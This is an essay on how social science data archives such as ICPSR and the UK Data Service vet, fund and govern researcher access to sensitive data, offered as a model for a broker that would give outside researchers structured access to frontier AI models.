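# Research data archives such as ICPSR and the UK Data Service as models for brokering access to frontier AI models

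## What research data archives do and why they are compared with access to AI models

A research data archive takes in data from others, documents and preserves them, and gives researchers access. The person, agency or company that supplies the data, called the depositor, sets conditions on their use. Much of what archives hold is microdata, which are records about individual people, households or firms rather than published totals. Social scientists have relied on these archives for about sixty years. More recently, writers on AI policy have proposed a similar go-between for access to the most capable AI models, which private companies mostly keep on their own servers. The archives' long record offers a way to judge that proposal.

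### Why researchers need a go-between

Good data cost a lot to collect. Understanding Society, a British survey that returns to the same households each round, interviews every member aged 16 or over and gives children aged 10 to 15 a paper questionnaire. Each round takes 24 months of fieldwork. The Institute for Social and Economic Research (ISER) at the University of Essex, which runs the survey, announced a further £100 million for it from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's public funder of social science (ISER, 2023). Few research teams could pay for a survey like this, so most must work with data that somebody else owns.

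Researchers seldom share data when a stranger asks. For *Expanding the data Ark*, Dulitzki, Crane and colleagues (2024) looked for the data behind 160 of the most cited social science papers. Fourteen papers came with their data. The team emailed authors about the other 146 and sent two reminders, but the data for 117 remained unavailable, and nobody replied about 93 of those. Of the 21 authors who refused, eleven gave legal or ethical reasons, ten said the data did not belong to them, and only one wanted to keep the data for exclusive use. The emails named no particular research purpose, which may have reduced the response. Published promises to share data do not help much either. For *Data sharing statements*, a study of clinical research, investigators emailed 419 authors who had stated that their data were available on request. Of the 137 who answered, 43 were ready to share and another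 49 attached conditions.

An archive can ease several of these obstacles. Its staff can check a file for legal and ethical risks, prepare it for other researchers to use, and keep it after the original team has disbanded. An archive also reduces the number of agreements needed. Richard Welpton of the ESRC writes in *Future Data Services* that without data services, researchers would have to collect their own data or apply to owners one by one, often without knowing what already existed. In principle, 50 owners and 1,000 researchers could need 50,000 separate agreements, but only 1,050 if each signs once with an archive. The actual reduction is smaller because some owners still insist on approving each project themselves.

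### One dataset, from deposit to use

For example, the UK Data Service, which distributes Understanding Society, accepts files only once a licence is in place, according to its *Submit data and documentation*. Under its *Deposit Licence Agreement* (2024), the owner keeps the copyright and may offer the same data elsewhere. The depositor chooses the level of access. Either side may end the agreement with six months' written notice, after which the archive deletes or returns the data unless the law requires it to keep them. One clause favours the archive by treating the depositor as having consented to a change in the access conditions if they don't reply to its written proposal within 30 days.

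Staff then decide how much work the dataset needs. The UK Data Archive's *Curation process* sets out four processing standards, and staff choose one based on the condition of the files, the documentation, the likely level of use and whether people will browse the data online. Curators compare the data with the questionnaires and technical reports, run software that finds errors and missing labels, and look for answers that could identify someone. Bolton explains in *Matching the CURATE(D) standard* that when curators find a problem, they agree on a repair with the owner and make it in code, which they keep as a record of every change. If the documentation has gaps, they ask for more or write it themselves.

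The archive then creates a catalogue record with a permanent identifier, which still leads to a description of the data even if the owner withdraws them. It uses scripts to produce one set of files for users, in the formats of common statistics packages, and another for preservation, in a format that doesn't depend on any particular program. The archive keeps several backups and moves its files to new formats as these become common.

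How users access a dataset depends on the version. Anyone who registers and accepts a licence can download the standard files of Understanding Society, which the UK Data Service lists as its most downloaded study between April 2020 and March 2022. ADR UK, a programme for research on administrative records, lists in its catalogue a more detailed edition that adds full dates of birth and grid references. Researchers can work on that edition only inside a secure system.

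Archives generally distinguish open, registered and restricted data. Anyone may download open data without giving a name; the UK Data Service reserves this level for files that contain no personal information and carry no remaining risk of disclosure. Registered data, which the Service calls "safeguarded", have been anonymised but still carry some risk, so users must identify themselves and accept terms. Restricted data could identify someone, so they go only to approved users under a signed agreement. The line between registered and restricted data is not always clear. The UK Data Service's *Access levels and conditions* includes safeguarded collections that users can access only with the depositor's permission and under a special licence, which makes them restricted data in practice. CESSDA's *Specification for interoperable access conditions in CDC*, written for a shared European catalogue,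 treats "safeguarded" as one kind of restricted access.

### Secure rooms, checked results and the Five Safes

For the most sensitive microdata, archives and statistical offices use a trusted research environment, a secure computing system in which approved researchers analyse data they cannot take away. To enter the UK Data Service's version, researchers need training, accreditation, approval for a project that serves the public good, and an agreement that their institution has countersigned. They then work on an approved device at that institution, in a secure booth elsewhere, or in a safe room on the Essex campus. Such systems typically block internet access and prevent uploads and downloads, as Green, Ritchie and Smith (2020) describe in *Understanding output checking*, a report for the European Union's statistical office.

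Researchers need to publish their results, so archives check those results before they leave the secure environment, to stop individual records from getting out. This review is called output checking. Safe Researcher Training's *Statistical disclosure control* (2025) illustrates the danger with a teaching example, a table that sorts 150 people by sex and by whether they have the fragile X gene.

| | Without the gene | With the gene | Total |
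|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| Men | 58 | 1 | 59 |
| Total | 143 | 7 | 150 |

The table shows one man with the gene but does not name him. A neighbour who already knows that he took part and has the gene learns little from the table except that he is the only such man in it. But if a second table gives the average income of men with the gene, the neighbour can read off his income. Blanking out the 1 does not hide it if the row total remains, because anyone can subtract 58 from 59. The researcher can recalculate the totals after blanking, round the numbers, or merge categories until the small cell disappears. Some environments set a fixed minimum count. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* bars any count below 10, including zero, so the 6, the 1 and the 7 in this table would all fail.

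Such rules are stricter than the evidence of harm requires. Green and colleagues find little support for the claim that a single observation definitely exposes a known person. They say statistical offices keep the rules because caution rarely spoils genuine research, and because someone could use even a harmless single observation to attack an office's reputation. The rules also cannot catch every risk. Two tables that are harmless apart may reveal a person when someone subtracts one from the other, and no checker can compare a new result with every past and future one. Checking also takes skilled people, and *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) cites a British finding that secure environments were already short of them.

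Output checking is one part of a wider scheme for judging access. The Five Safes consist of five questions. Is the project appropriate, lawful and ethical? Can the people be trusted? Does the setting limit misuse and mistakes? Is there a disclosure risk in the data themselves? Do the outputs give anyone away? The answers count jointly, so a strong control in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, give rough ratings of how much control a statistical office has under different arrangements:

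| | Open files | Download by registered users | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not applicable | medium | high |
| Projects | very low | low | high |
| Settings | very low | low | very high |
| Data | low | high | low |
| Outputs | very high | low | high |

The fourth row shows why people accept the inconvenience of a secure room. The office can't supervise how a file is used after a registered user downloads it, so it must remove detail beforehand. In an enclave, the office controls nearly everything else, so it can leave the detail in.

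### The comparison with frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and its developer is in much the same position as the reluctant data owner. Outside researchers want to study these models, for example to find out whether they have dangerous abilities, but developers hesitate to expose valuable property. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a middle course in which people use a model without receiving a copy, much as a researcher uses microdata in a secure room. Developers now offer a good deal of such access, but decisions about it "remain ad hoc", according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper that Google supported. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane) proposed that an American public body provide structured access to models.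 Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) went further, arguing that an independent body should vet researchers, allocate subsidised use and authorise deeper access, because developers should not have the final decision. An access broker is an institution of this kind, which arranges and supervises outside researchers' access on agreed terms.

Archives have already brokered similar access for a technology company. The Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta's API Products* describes how ICPSR, the large American archive, vetted researchers who wanted to use Meta's library of posts. In December 2025, Meta (2025) announced that CASD, a French secure data centre, would review the proposals instead. The precedent is limited because the library holds public content from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, whereas a frontier model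 is the product its developer sells. Some evaluators also need to alter a model's internals, which Hurel and colleagues rate as the riskiest kind of access. By contrast, an archive user gets a copy or a session and leaves the preserved original unchanged.

Small-cell rules, such as withholding counts below ten, protect the people in the data, who are usually neither the depositor nor the user. A model broker would instead have to protect the developer's secrets and the public's safety, and such rules would not help it judge the risk to either.

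An access broker would need to be funded, neutral and trusted, and each criterion needs a test that an institution could fail. A broker counts as funded if it has enough income to keep operating after losing a funder, so a large grant proves little if the broker would close when the grant ends.

"Neutral" means that users get the same terms whatever their findings. A researcher whose last paper embarrassed an owner should face the same form, price and wait as anybody else. Mozilla complains that developers who run their own access programmes can favour work that suits them or threatens them less. Independent archives can have the same problem, because a depositor who approves each project can favour some over others. Proposals for access to AI models also differ on how much discretion the owner should keep. Mozilla cites one plan for a review board whose advice a developer could reject, and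 compares it with European Union law on online platforms, which lets a platform refuse researchers' requests for data only on narrow grounds.

"Trusted" means that owners and users go on taking part. Owners who lose confidence can withdraw, and the six months' notice in the British deposit licence makes that easy. Users can also give up. Welpton, who carried out a review for the ESRC, heard of unclear forms and long waits for sensitive data, and of research that people had abandoned as a result. A service that never leaked a record could therefore still fail to be trusted in this sense.

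Most of the evidence comes from five institutions. ICPSR, the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research at the University of Michigan, is a membership body that curates and shares data it does not own. The UK Data Service is publicly funded and now offers more than 10,000 datasets, according to its *10,000 data collections*. CESSDA ERIC, the Consortium of European Social Science Data Archives, links national archives through a European legal form whose members are mainly states. The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers let approved researchers work on confidential government microdata at 37 secure locations, and *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) calls them "a proven model" for opening up online platforms' data. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers and charges approved researchers for access.

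## Membership fees and an elected council: ICPSR

Whoever funds an access broker may expect a say in how it behaves. ICPSR's founders asked the users' universities to pay. Each member institution pays a yearly fee, its staff and students get the data, and its representative helps elect the council that governs the consortium. The fees have come in reliably for more than sixty years, but they now cover only about a sixth of ICPSR's spending. Most of the rest comes from government agencies and foundations that pay for particular projects.

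### A consortium built on election surveys

During the 1950s the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan built up a near-monopoly on survey data about American national elections. Political scientists elsewhere wanted the data, and Warren Miller, who led the election research, needed money and allies to keep the surveys going. According to Blalock, Bogue and colleagues (1989), *Report of the ICPSR Review Committee*, he proposed that other universities pay a fee and back Michigan's applications for large grants in return for the data and summer training in how to analyse them. A grant from the Stern Family Fund made it possible to launch the consortium in 1962.

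Miller went from campus to campus asking for $2,500 a year. He later compared himself to the hero of *Death of a Salesman*, according to *The Founding and Early Years*, a personal history by Erik Austin, who worked at ICPSR for 41 years. Miller's task was hard because scholars treated their data as a private asset and universities were not used to paying a rival for a service. Some administrators suspected they would be financing Michigan's prestige at the expense of their own. Others worried that a central archive would leave their local data libraries with nothing to trade. Early council members spent much of their time calming these fears and finding Miller the right person to talk to at each university.

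Accounts differ on how many universities founded the consortium. Blalock and colleagues give 18 besides Michigan. Austin checked the membership records because people at more than two dozen universities remembered theirs as an original member, and he counted 21 besides Michigan. The review's own table shows 25 members in the first fiscal year and $60,000 in dues, equal to 24 full fees. Universities probably kept joining during that year, so the number depends on the date of the count.

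The consortium always had income besides dues. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, awarded $95,000 in the first year, more than all the members' dues combined. By 1967–68 its award had grown to $477,000, compared with $325,000 in dues. NSF and the Ford Foundation also paid staff to turn old election returns and congressional votes into computer files, which brought historians into the consortium.

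### Federal cuts and a quarrel with the host

Membership dues partly offset the federal research cuts under President Nixon. NSF's award fell to $100,000 by 1972–73. Between 1969–70 and 1972–73, the consortium's total budget shrank from $1.22 million to $853,000, while dues grew from $413,000 to $606,000, raising their share of the budget from 34% to 71%. The consortium had raised its fees and signed up groups of campuses that joined together, starting with California's state colleges. Membership fell from 229 to 203 between 1974–75 and 1976–77, but total dues still grew by a fifth because fees were higher.

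The Reagan administration then set out to end federal support for social science. ICPSR's managers expected members to drop out, but membership grew from 247 in 1980–81 to 325 in 1986–87. Austin's *The 1980s* offers several explanations: staff recruited harder, old data became more valuable when researchers could not get money to collect new data, and ICPSR held its fees down. Doctoral universities paid $6,400 a year until 1985. ICPSR also found other federal sponsors, mainly agencies concerned with crime and ageing.

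ICPSR's growth caused trouble within the University of Michigan. ICPSR was then part of the Center for Political Studies, one of several centres in the university's Institute for Social Research. By 1989 it accounted for about 45% of that centre's budget, and most of its users were no longer political scientists. Members' dues supplied 48% of ICPSR's budget, and the university supplied 8%, mostly by passing back summer-school tuition. Yet the centre appointed ICPSR's director, and ICPSR had to apply to the centre for a share of the indirect costs, the money sponsors add to a grant for overheads such as buildings and accounting.

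Each side believed it was subsidising the other. Blalock and colleagues first hoped that clearer accounts would settle the question, then concluded that either side could interpret the accounts in its own favour. In late 1987 the centre's director began a review of ICPSR's director without the council's agreement, and the resulting dispute led to the committee's appointment. All five committee members had once sat on the ICPSR council, so the council could expect a sympathetic hearing, but their diagnosis is persuasive. They blamed the structure more than the personalities, because ICPSR's director had to serve "two masters", the centre and the council, whose interests had diverged.

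The reviewers recommended taking ICPSR out of the centre and giving the council real influence over the choice of director. According to ICPSR's own history of the 1990s, new governing documents in 1991 left ICPSR where it was, and that same year the centre's director chose the next ICPSR director from a list of three after talking to the council's chair. The university did not separate ICPSR from the centre until 1998, so for nine years the people who supplied about half the money could not get the review's main recommendation carried out.

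### What members pay

ICPSR's bylaws sort American members by a standard scheme such as the Carnegie Classification, which groups colleges by the degrees they award and how much research they do. They sort members abroad by size. ICPSR also considers how much data an institution uses. Institutions can join as a federation, or a whole country can take out a national membership, and each group negotiates a joint fee. California State University's campuses belong as a group, and the bylaws of the system's social science council, SSRIC (2016), allow them to send up to ten people to the members' meeting.

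In the fiscal year ending June 2024, 823 members paid $4.72 million, an average of about $5,700. The founders' $2,500 would be worth roughly $26,000 in 2024 prices. ICPSR has kept fees low by recruiting widely, although the comparison is inexact because the founders were mostly large research universities and many of today's members are small colleges. A model broker with 50 member institutions would have to charge each of them about $94,000 to raise the same sum.

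A university that misses a year's dues can remain an ICPSR member if it agrees to make up the shortfall within five years. According to ICPSR's *October 3-4, 2024 Council Minutes* (2024), the consortium was also subsidising seven memberships, because staff had found that members they helped were more likely to resume paying than members they allowed to leave. Leaving has become easier since 1989, when a member had to give a full year's notice and, if it later rejoined, pay half a year's dues on top of the normal fee. The current bylaws only encourage a year's notice, although a university that leaves must normally stop using the data it obtained as a member.

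Under ICPSR's *Constitution*, each member has one vote regardless of its fee category. Individuals outside the membership can get data by signing a loan agreement and paying a charge. Non-member institutions, including companies, can buy an annual subscription priced in line with members' dues. Subscribers get data and user support but have no part in governance. A broker that sold services to AI developers could likewise charge them without giving them a role in governance.

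The constitution reserves dues for services to members and requires a year's notice of any increase. In June 2025 the council approved a 3% increase for fiscal 2027, which began in July 2026. This would add about $150,000 a year to dues of about $4.9 million, provided no members leave because of it. Because dues change slowly, the consortium can plan around them but cannot use them to cover a sudden shortfall.

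### When sponsors pay for data to be free

An archive does most of its work on a dataset, such as cleaning and documenting the files, before the first download. Each additional user then adds little to the cost, so an agency that has paid for the work usually wants everyone to have the results. ICPSR opened a topical archive on ageing in 1976 and one on criminal justice in 1978. Others followed on health, drug use, child care and the arts, each backed by a government agency or foundation. Lyle (2014), in *ICPSR*, writes that these archives and the members together support shared systems that neither could have built alone.

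The arrangement also weakens the reason to join. A university that pays nothing can download the sponsored data as easily as one that pays thousands of dollars a year. If enough universities expect others to pay, too little money remains for datasets without a sponsor and for the systems that every collection relies on. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It gets worse as sponsors make more collections free, because membership then adds less to what a university can already get without paying.

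Linda Detterman, who works on membership at ICPSR, told its council in October 2024 that many people think they can get similar resources for free. At the same meeting Margaret Levenstein, then ICPSR's director, presented a change to openICPSR, the service through which researchers publish their own data. Researchers at member institutions would publish without charge, and anybody could still download the data. Staff would review deposits from non-members to decide whether they were significant enough to accept. According to the minutes, free deposit combined with free access is "not sustainable". The change would in effect make depositing data, rather than downloading it, the privilege of membership. That makes sense because funders and journals increasingly require researchers to share their data.

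Members can also buy training at a discount or with a scholarship, but training doesn't subsidise the archive. The 2024 summer programme took in about $1.9 million and lost around $30,000, or $190,000 counting the scholarships that ICPSR funded.

Membership has held up despite free-riding. It grew from 369 in fiscal 1998 to 740 in fiscal 2013, according to the Center for Research Libraries, while ICPSR opened several sponsored archives. In fiscal 2024 six institutions joined and seven left. Free-riding is more likely to have limited what ICPSR can charge. Dues income rose by about 9% between fiscal 2021 and 2024, while American consumer prices rose nearly twice as much. Tight university budgets could explain that just as well, and these figures aren't enough to separate the two causes.

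### Steady dues, unsteady grants

ICPSR reported total revenue of $12.0 million for fiscal 2021 and $27.4 million for fiscal 2024. Almost all of the growth came from sponsors.

| Fiscal year | Dues | Sponsored awards | Total revenue | Total spending | Dues as share of revenue | Dues as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.34m | $4.5m | $12.0m | $17.6m | 36% | 25% |
| 2022 | $4.54m | $12.2m | $20.5m | $22.3m | 22% | 20% |
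| 2024 | $4.7m | $20.0m | $27.4m | $27.3m | 17% | 17% |

The revenue column makes the change look larger than it was. In 2021 ICPSR spent $5.6 million more than it took in and still reported an operating surplus of $844,000, probably because award money reached the accounts in different years from the work it paid for. Dues as a share of spending are a better guide, and they still fell from a quarter to a sixth in three years. One cause was a new project with NSF to build the Research Data Ecosystem, a set of systems for storing and sharing research data, which ICPSR announced in its 2022 report. ICPSR also ran an operating deficit of $1.87 million that year.

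Part of a sponsor's award covers the direct cost of a project, and part goes to overheads. In fiscal 2024, overhead payments and computing charges to sponsored projects brought in $8.4 million, or 54% of the operating income from which ICPSR pays for its general staff and systems. Membership dues made up 30%. Cancelling a grant therefore ends the project and also removes money that helps to pay for the curators, programmers and managers who work on all the collections.

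If every sponsored project stopped at once and ICPSR cut nothing, it would have about $7.1 million a year, on the 2024 figures, to meet operating costs of $14.7 million. Its reported fund balance of $10.2 million would cover the shortfall for about 16 months. In practice managers would cut staff long before then, and the dues alone would pay half of the operating salary bill. ICPSR does well on the test of whether a broker could keep going after losing a funder, provided it loses only one sponsor. It might also survive a general federal withdrawal, but as a much smaller archive.

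It came closer to that second case in 2025, when the Institute of Museum and Library Services, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and NSF terminated grants to ICPSR. ICPSR's *Council Minutes* (2025) for June report Levenstein's assurance that the consortium was not in financial distress, and the figures support her. Managers expected to end the year with a surplus of $1.6 million to $1.7 million. ICPSR had more than 160 sponsored projects, so any single cancellation was unlikely to be fatal. Membership stood at 824, and dues were $200,000 above projections, partly because some members had paid early.

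ICPSR expected dues to fall short in fiscal 2026, forecasting about $4.9 million against a target of $5.15 million. Sweden planned to end its national membership after that year because of budget cuts, and staff were negotiating with some of the largest data users to keep them from leaving too. American universities depend on the same federal agencies as ICPSR, so federal cuts can reduce both of its main sources of income, dues and grants. In the early 1980s, by contrast, membership grew as grants shrank.

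ICPSR's other defence is its reserve, which held about $10 million in June 2025, against a total budget of roughly $30 million. Levenstein suggested aiming for half a year's budget, or $15 million, possibly with the help of a fundraising campaign. Individual donations had already reached a record, thanks to appeals for DataLumos, ICPSR's repository for government data at risk of deletion. In the 1980s, accountants at the host institute criticised ICPSR for carrying a reserve at all. The agreement with the university now requires one large enough to cover three months of normal staff costs and the expected cost of dismissals.

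### What the council decides

The council has twelve elected members, who serve four-year terms, with half the seats up for election every two years. A nominating committee draws up the list of candidates. It consists of the council's chair, the other council members in the second half of their terms, and at least two outsiders whom the chair picks. Member institutions' representatives, ICPSR's senior staff and the host institution can all suggest names, and the representatives can add candidates before the vote. Candidates must come from member institutions.

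This gives sitting council members considerable influence over who succeeds them. ICPSR describes the membership as having "approved" new council members, which sounds more like assent to a list than a contested election. Representatives can bypass the council, however. A majority of them can change the bylaws by postal ballot, and 25 members can petition for a change to the constitution, which then needs a two-thirds vote. Members take complaints about service first to the executive director and then to the council, which must investigate. Staff can also take grievances to the council.

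The council also votes on the budget. It can force a revision, but it cannot insist on its own figures without starting the consortium's separation from the University of Michigan. Under ICPSR's *Memorandum of Agreement*, signed with the university in October 1998, the executive director drafts a budget and the Institute for Social Research checks it before the council votes. If the council rejects it, the director writes another. If the council rejects that one too, the second rejection counts as a year's notice that the consortium is leaving the university.

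It has not come close to doing so in recent years, and the votes in 2024 and 2025 were unanimous. Staff may have consulted members well beforehand, but for a long time the members may not have understood what they were approving. In 2021, after questions going back to 2016, ICPSR reorganised its budget process so that the council could tell the core budget from the sponsored projects. The council votes only on the core budget, which excludes the direct costs of sponsored projects. In June 2025 it approved operating spending of $15.5 million, about half of what the whole organisation expected to spend. For sponsored projects, the sponsor's contract matters more than the members' vote.

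### How independent ICPSR is

The University of Michigan employs ICPSR's staff and holds the consortium's money. The council chooses the executive director, but the director of the Institute for Social Research makes the offer, sets the salary and reviews performance each year. The institute's director also appoints any interim head, for up to a year, or two if the council's chair agrees. The university makes every other personnel decision. This arrangement is better for the members than the one they had in 1991. The council and the institute each choose two people for the search committee, and ICPSR's managers choose one, so neither the council nor the institute can fill the shortlist by itself.

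How the two sides have used these powers is harder to judge, because they have tended to agree. In 2009 the institute's director made George Alter acting head with the council's full support (The University Record, 2009), and two years later appointed him permanently after the council backed him unanimously. The current search for Levenstein's successor is the next test. She was due to leave the directorship in August 2026, with her deputy Trent Alexander as interim director, according to the Data Rescue Project's *Thank you Maggie Levenstein, outgoing ICPSR Director*.

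The council's strongest protection is that it can leave. Either side may end the agreement with a year's notice. The consortium would keep any money left after paying its debts and the right to distribute the data deposited with it, while the university would keep the computers and office equipment. A host that owned the licences could deter the council from leaving by withholding the whole collection. But the staff would still work for Michigan, and sponsors would have to agree to move their grants. The threat to leave is credible enough to make the university listen, but leaving would be so difficult that the council would do it only in a serious dispute.

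In fiscal 2024 ICPSR received $417,000 from the University of Michigan and the institute, and paid them $2.2 million in building charges, overheads and a levy for the provost, the university's chief academic officer. Michigan supplies office space, payroll and accounting in return, so these figures don't prove that it makes a profit, but they could easily restart the old argument about who subsidises whom.

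Sponsors have a different kind of influence, and the council has turned them down at least once. In 1970–71 the Office of Naval Research awarded $242,500 for an archive on international relations, equal to about a fifth of that year's budget. European scholars and some Americans asked whether the defence establishment would gain influence over the consortium, and the council recommended taking no more money from the Navy or similar sources, even though other federal funds were shrinking. About ten years later, social scientists at the Central Intelligence Agency asked to join as ordinary members. The council let the request lapse after European members warned that the agency's presence would endanger their own membership.

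Both decisions protected the consortium's reputation for independence. But the second is hard to reconcile with neutrality, if neutrality means offering every user the same terms. The agency's researchers had not misused data, and ICPSR kept them out because of their employer and because other customers objected. A model broker with both military and foreign members could face the same choice, and an elected council would probably side with the larger group of fee-payers.

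Most sponsor influence is less visible, because it works through what the archive collects. Blalock and colleagues found in 1989 that data arrived promptly in fields with a paying agency, such as criminal justice, and unevenly in others. They wanted a committee to check that sponsored work did not displace what members needed. But managers had reason to accept sponsors' money. When the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation offered a small grant in 1980 to archive data on doctors' practices, Austin doubted that ICPSR's users would want them. His director told him to accept, since it might lead to more. The grant changed the archive's direction and led to nearly a hundred health collections, some of which researchers used heavily.

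Pressure from sponsors can also narrow a collection. Levenstein told the council in June 2025 that conditions tied to federal money were leading researchers to censor themselves, and that questions about gender identity and sexuality were disappearing from data. ICPSR could still offer its existing data on equal terms, but it could not make agencies collect what they had stopped collecting, and short grants gave it little bargaining power. ICPSR's *April 2024 Minutes* (2024) record that its archive on addiction and HIV secured new funding only in the short interval between Congress passing a budget and the old money running out.

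The council also cannot override American law. In 2025 ICPSR was taking legal advice on new federal restrictions on sharing "bulk data" with users in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. If the restrictions apply to a dataset, a university in one of those countries may be unable to receive it even if it has paid its dues.

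## Public funding in fixed terms: the UK Data Service

The ESRC funds the UK Data Service through awards that last several years, and non-commercial researchers use it free of charge. Unlike ICPSR, the service has no members to pay fees or elect a council. When an award runs out, the ESRC can reorganise the service, cut its budget or look for another organisation to run it. So far it has kept the University of Essex in charge. The university's UK Data Archive, which opened in 1967 under another name, leads the service in partnership with other institutions.

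### Three bids for a national archive

In the early 1960s some British social scientists worried that researchers were repeating expensive surveys because they did not know what others had collected. They also feared that British data were going to American buyers. In December 1963 they formed the Social and Economic Archive Committee, based at Political and Economic Planning (PEP), a London think-tank. Five of its members invited proposals for a national archive in March 1966. By May they had received three, from PEP, the University of Essex and the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), the public funder that later became the ESRC.

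Every bidder had a colleague among the five judges, according to *Across the Decades* (2007), the UK Data Archive's fortieth-anniversary history. Michael Young, the SSRC's first chair, had written the council's bid. Richard Lipsey came from Essex and John Madge from PEP.

PEP's bid had little detail and relied mainly on the argument that a national archive belonged in London. Young wanted the funding council to run the archive directly. He argued that its advice on research methods would then carry more weight with grant applicants, and that the council could attract and keep better staff than a university. He expected the council to have more success getting census and survey data from government. He also thought it would be neutral between universities, so that all of them would use the archive.

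But London was expensive, and the SSRC had no computers. Young tried to borrow computing facilities from the London School of Economics through Claus Moser, who strongly opposed putting the archive at Essex, but did not succeed. Essex could start quickly and offered accommodation, computing time and funding for five staff, some part-time. The judges chose Essex and recommended that the archive have a close relationship with the SSRC, "short of direct control". They told Young that a recognised national archive would in time do most of what he wanted anyway.

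Young was at least partly right about government data, because the Archive had great trouble getting official surveys until the 1970s. But a unit inside the council would have had no university to share its costs. In October 1966 Allen Potter, who headed the Government department at Essex, asked the SSRC for £33,000 over five years, including £4,500 a year for staff and £1,000 a year for magnetic tape. These sums are small beside five extra staff and free use of a mainframe, so the university probably carried much of the real cost. The Archive opened as the SSRC Data Bank because Young thought the council's name would persuade people that the Archive would last.

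### How the awards changed

The SSRC renewed the Archive's funding after the first five years, although the Archive still held few datasets and its history lists no director between September 1970 and October 1972. A funder that judged it on results alone might have closed it. By 1982 the collection had grown to 2,000 studies.

In the early 1980s the government cut spending on universities, and on social science research in particular. It also put the SSRC, the Archive's main funder, at risk by ordering an inquiry into it under Lord Rothschild. Rothschild supported the council and the government agreed to keep it, but under political pressure the council dropped "science" from its title and became the ESRC in 1984. The Archive's collection grew much more slowly than in the late 1970s and did not reach 3,000 studies until 1993. The cuts may partly explain this, since they left less money for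 new surveys, although they also gave researchers a reason to reuse old ones.

The Archive relied on one grant for most of its first twenty years. Howard Newby, its director from 1983 to 1988, began raising money for separate projects, and the Archive had to alter its building to fit the new staff. Newby then left to chair the ESRC. In 1996 the Joint Information Systems Committee (Jisc), which supported computing in universities, started to fund the Archive directly because of its work for teaching. With a second regular funder, the Archive removed the ESRC's name from its own.

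The next change began in 2000, when the ESRC published a consultation paper on data archiving. The Economic and Social Data Service started in January 2003 and divided the work among four centres, two at Essex and two at Manchester, according to its *Annual Report 2003-2004*. The ESRC and Jisc funded it jointly. The Archive's core award for this period ran for 57 months, according to the University of Essex's *Research Grants and Contracts Awarded 2003-04*, so it probably ended in September 2007. A second term must have followed, because the service continued until 2012.

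In October 2012 the ESRC launched the UK Data Service, which absorbed the Economic and Social Data Service, the ESRC's census programme and a separate service for secure data. The University of Essex's *£17 million for new national data service based at Essex* (2012) put the investment at £17 million over five years. The Archive led the service, with partners at Manchester, Edinburgh, Southampton, University College London and Jisc, as listed in the UK Data Archive's *UK Data Service*.

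That award was due to end in 2017, and the current one did not begin until 2024. The ESRC kept the service going in between, on terms that are unclear. Neither the University of Essex's *Grants awarded 2016-17* nor its *Research Grants and Contracts Awarded 2017-18* includes a new award for the service. That would fit an extension of the 2012 grant, although the university may have recorded a new one in a different year. In October 2023 the ESRC announced £37.5 million for the six years to 2030.

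Only the choice in 1966 was clearly a contest between named bidders, and even then the committee had asked for the bids. The UK Data Service mentioned no rivals when it announced the current award. The funder's record is titled *UKDS recommissioning*, which doesn't establish whether there was a competition, because UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that has included the ESRC since 2018, also uses "recommissioning" for closed processes. UKRI's *UKCenLS recommissioning 2025-30*, a call to renew another research service, was open only to invited applicants. Essex may have won open competitions after 1966, but it is at least as likely that the ESRC invited it to reapply.

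### What the money is worth

The current award comes to £6.25 million a year. Inflation makes it look more generous beside the earlier ones than it is.

| Start of award | Length | Total | Per year | Per year in 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 (amount requested) | 5 years | £33,000 | £6,600 | £100,000 to £160,000 |
| 2012 | 5 years | £17m | £3.4m | about £4.7m |
| 2024 | 6 years | £37.5m | £6.25m | £6.25m |

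The range for 1967 is wide because Britain's consumer and retail price indices diverge over such a long period. After adjusting for the roughly 40% rise in consumer prices between 2012 and 2024, the current award is worth about a third more per year than the 2012 award, assuming that both totals cover the whole partnership. Inflation will reduce that increase before 2030. If the ESRC pays the same amount every year and prices rise by 2.5% annually, the last payment will buy about 12% less than the first.

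Five institutions share the award. According to the University of Manchester's *£7m investment in UK Data Service for social science skills training*, £7 million will support a team of 13 that leads on training and user support. At 2024 exchange rates, the whole award is worth about $8 million a year, around 70% more than ICPSR collected in membership dues in fiscal 2024. The funding lasts six years and does not depend on recruiting or keeping members.

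It would still do badly on the test of whether a broker could survive losing a funder. The UK Data Service's *Governance and funding* lists other income from research councils and European projects, but this pays for specific pieces of work. In 2016–17, for example, the Archive won nine contracts from the European consortium CESSDA, each lasting between five and 21 months. Together they were worth £268,000, about 8% of what the ESRC's 2012 award provided in an average year. Contracts like these could pay for a few specialists but not for a national service.

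### What the ESRC controls

The ESRC decides how much to spend and what the service is for, and it can change the service in the middle of an award. In October 2013, a year after the launch, the service received extra money to coordinate a new network for research on administrative records, according to the Center for Research Libraries' *UK Data Service*.

Besides this award, the council pays for many of the surveys that the service distributes and much of the research that uses them, and it requires the researchers it funds to offer their data for archiving. ESRC's *Data Infrastructure Strategy 2022 to 2027* (2022) calls the council the largest public funder of social and economic research data in the country, with more than £200 million invested over five years, or more than £40 million a year on average. The UK Data Service costs £6.25 million a year, about a sixth of that annual average.

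A fixed term is also only as secure as the funder's own budget. When the ESRC renewed its funding for ADR UK, it guaranteed one year. The next four depended on how much UKRI received in the government's spending review, according to UKRI's *Big data research initiative secures £15 million funding*. If the ESRC attached a similar condition to a five-year award for a model broker, the broker could not safely promise researchers multi-year projects.

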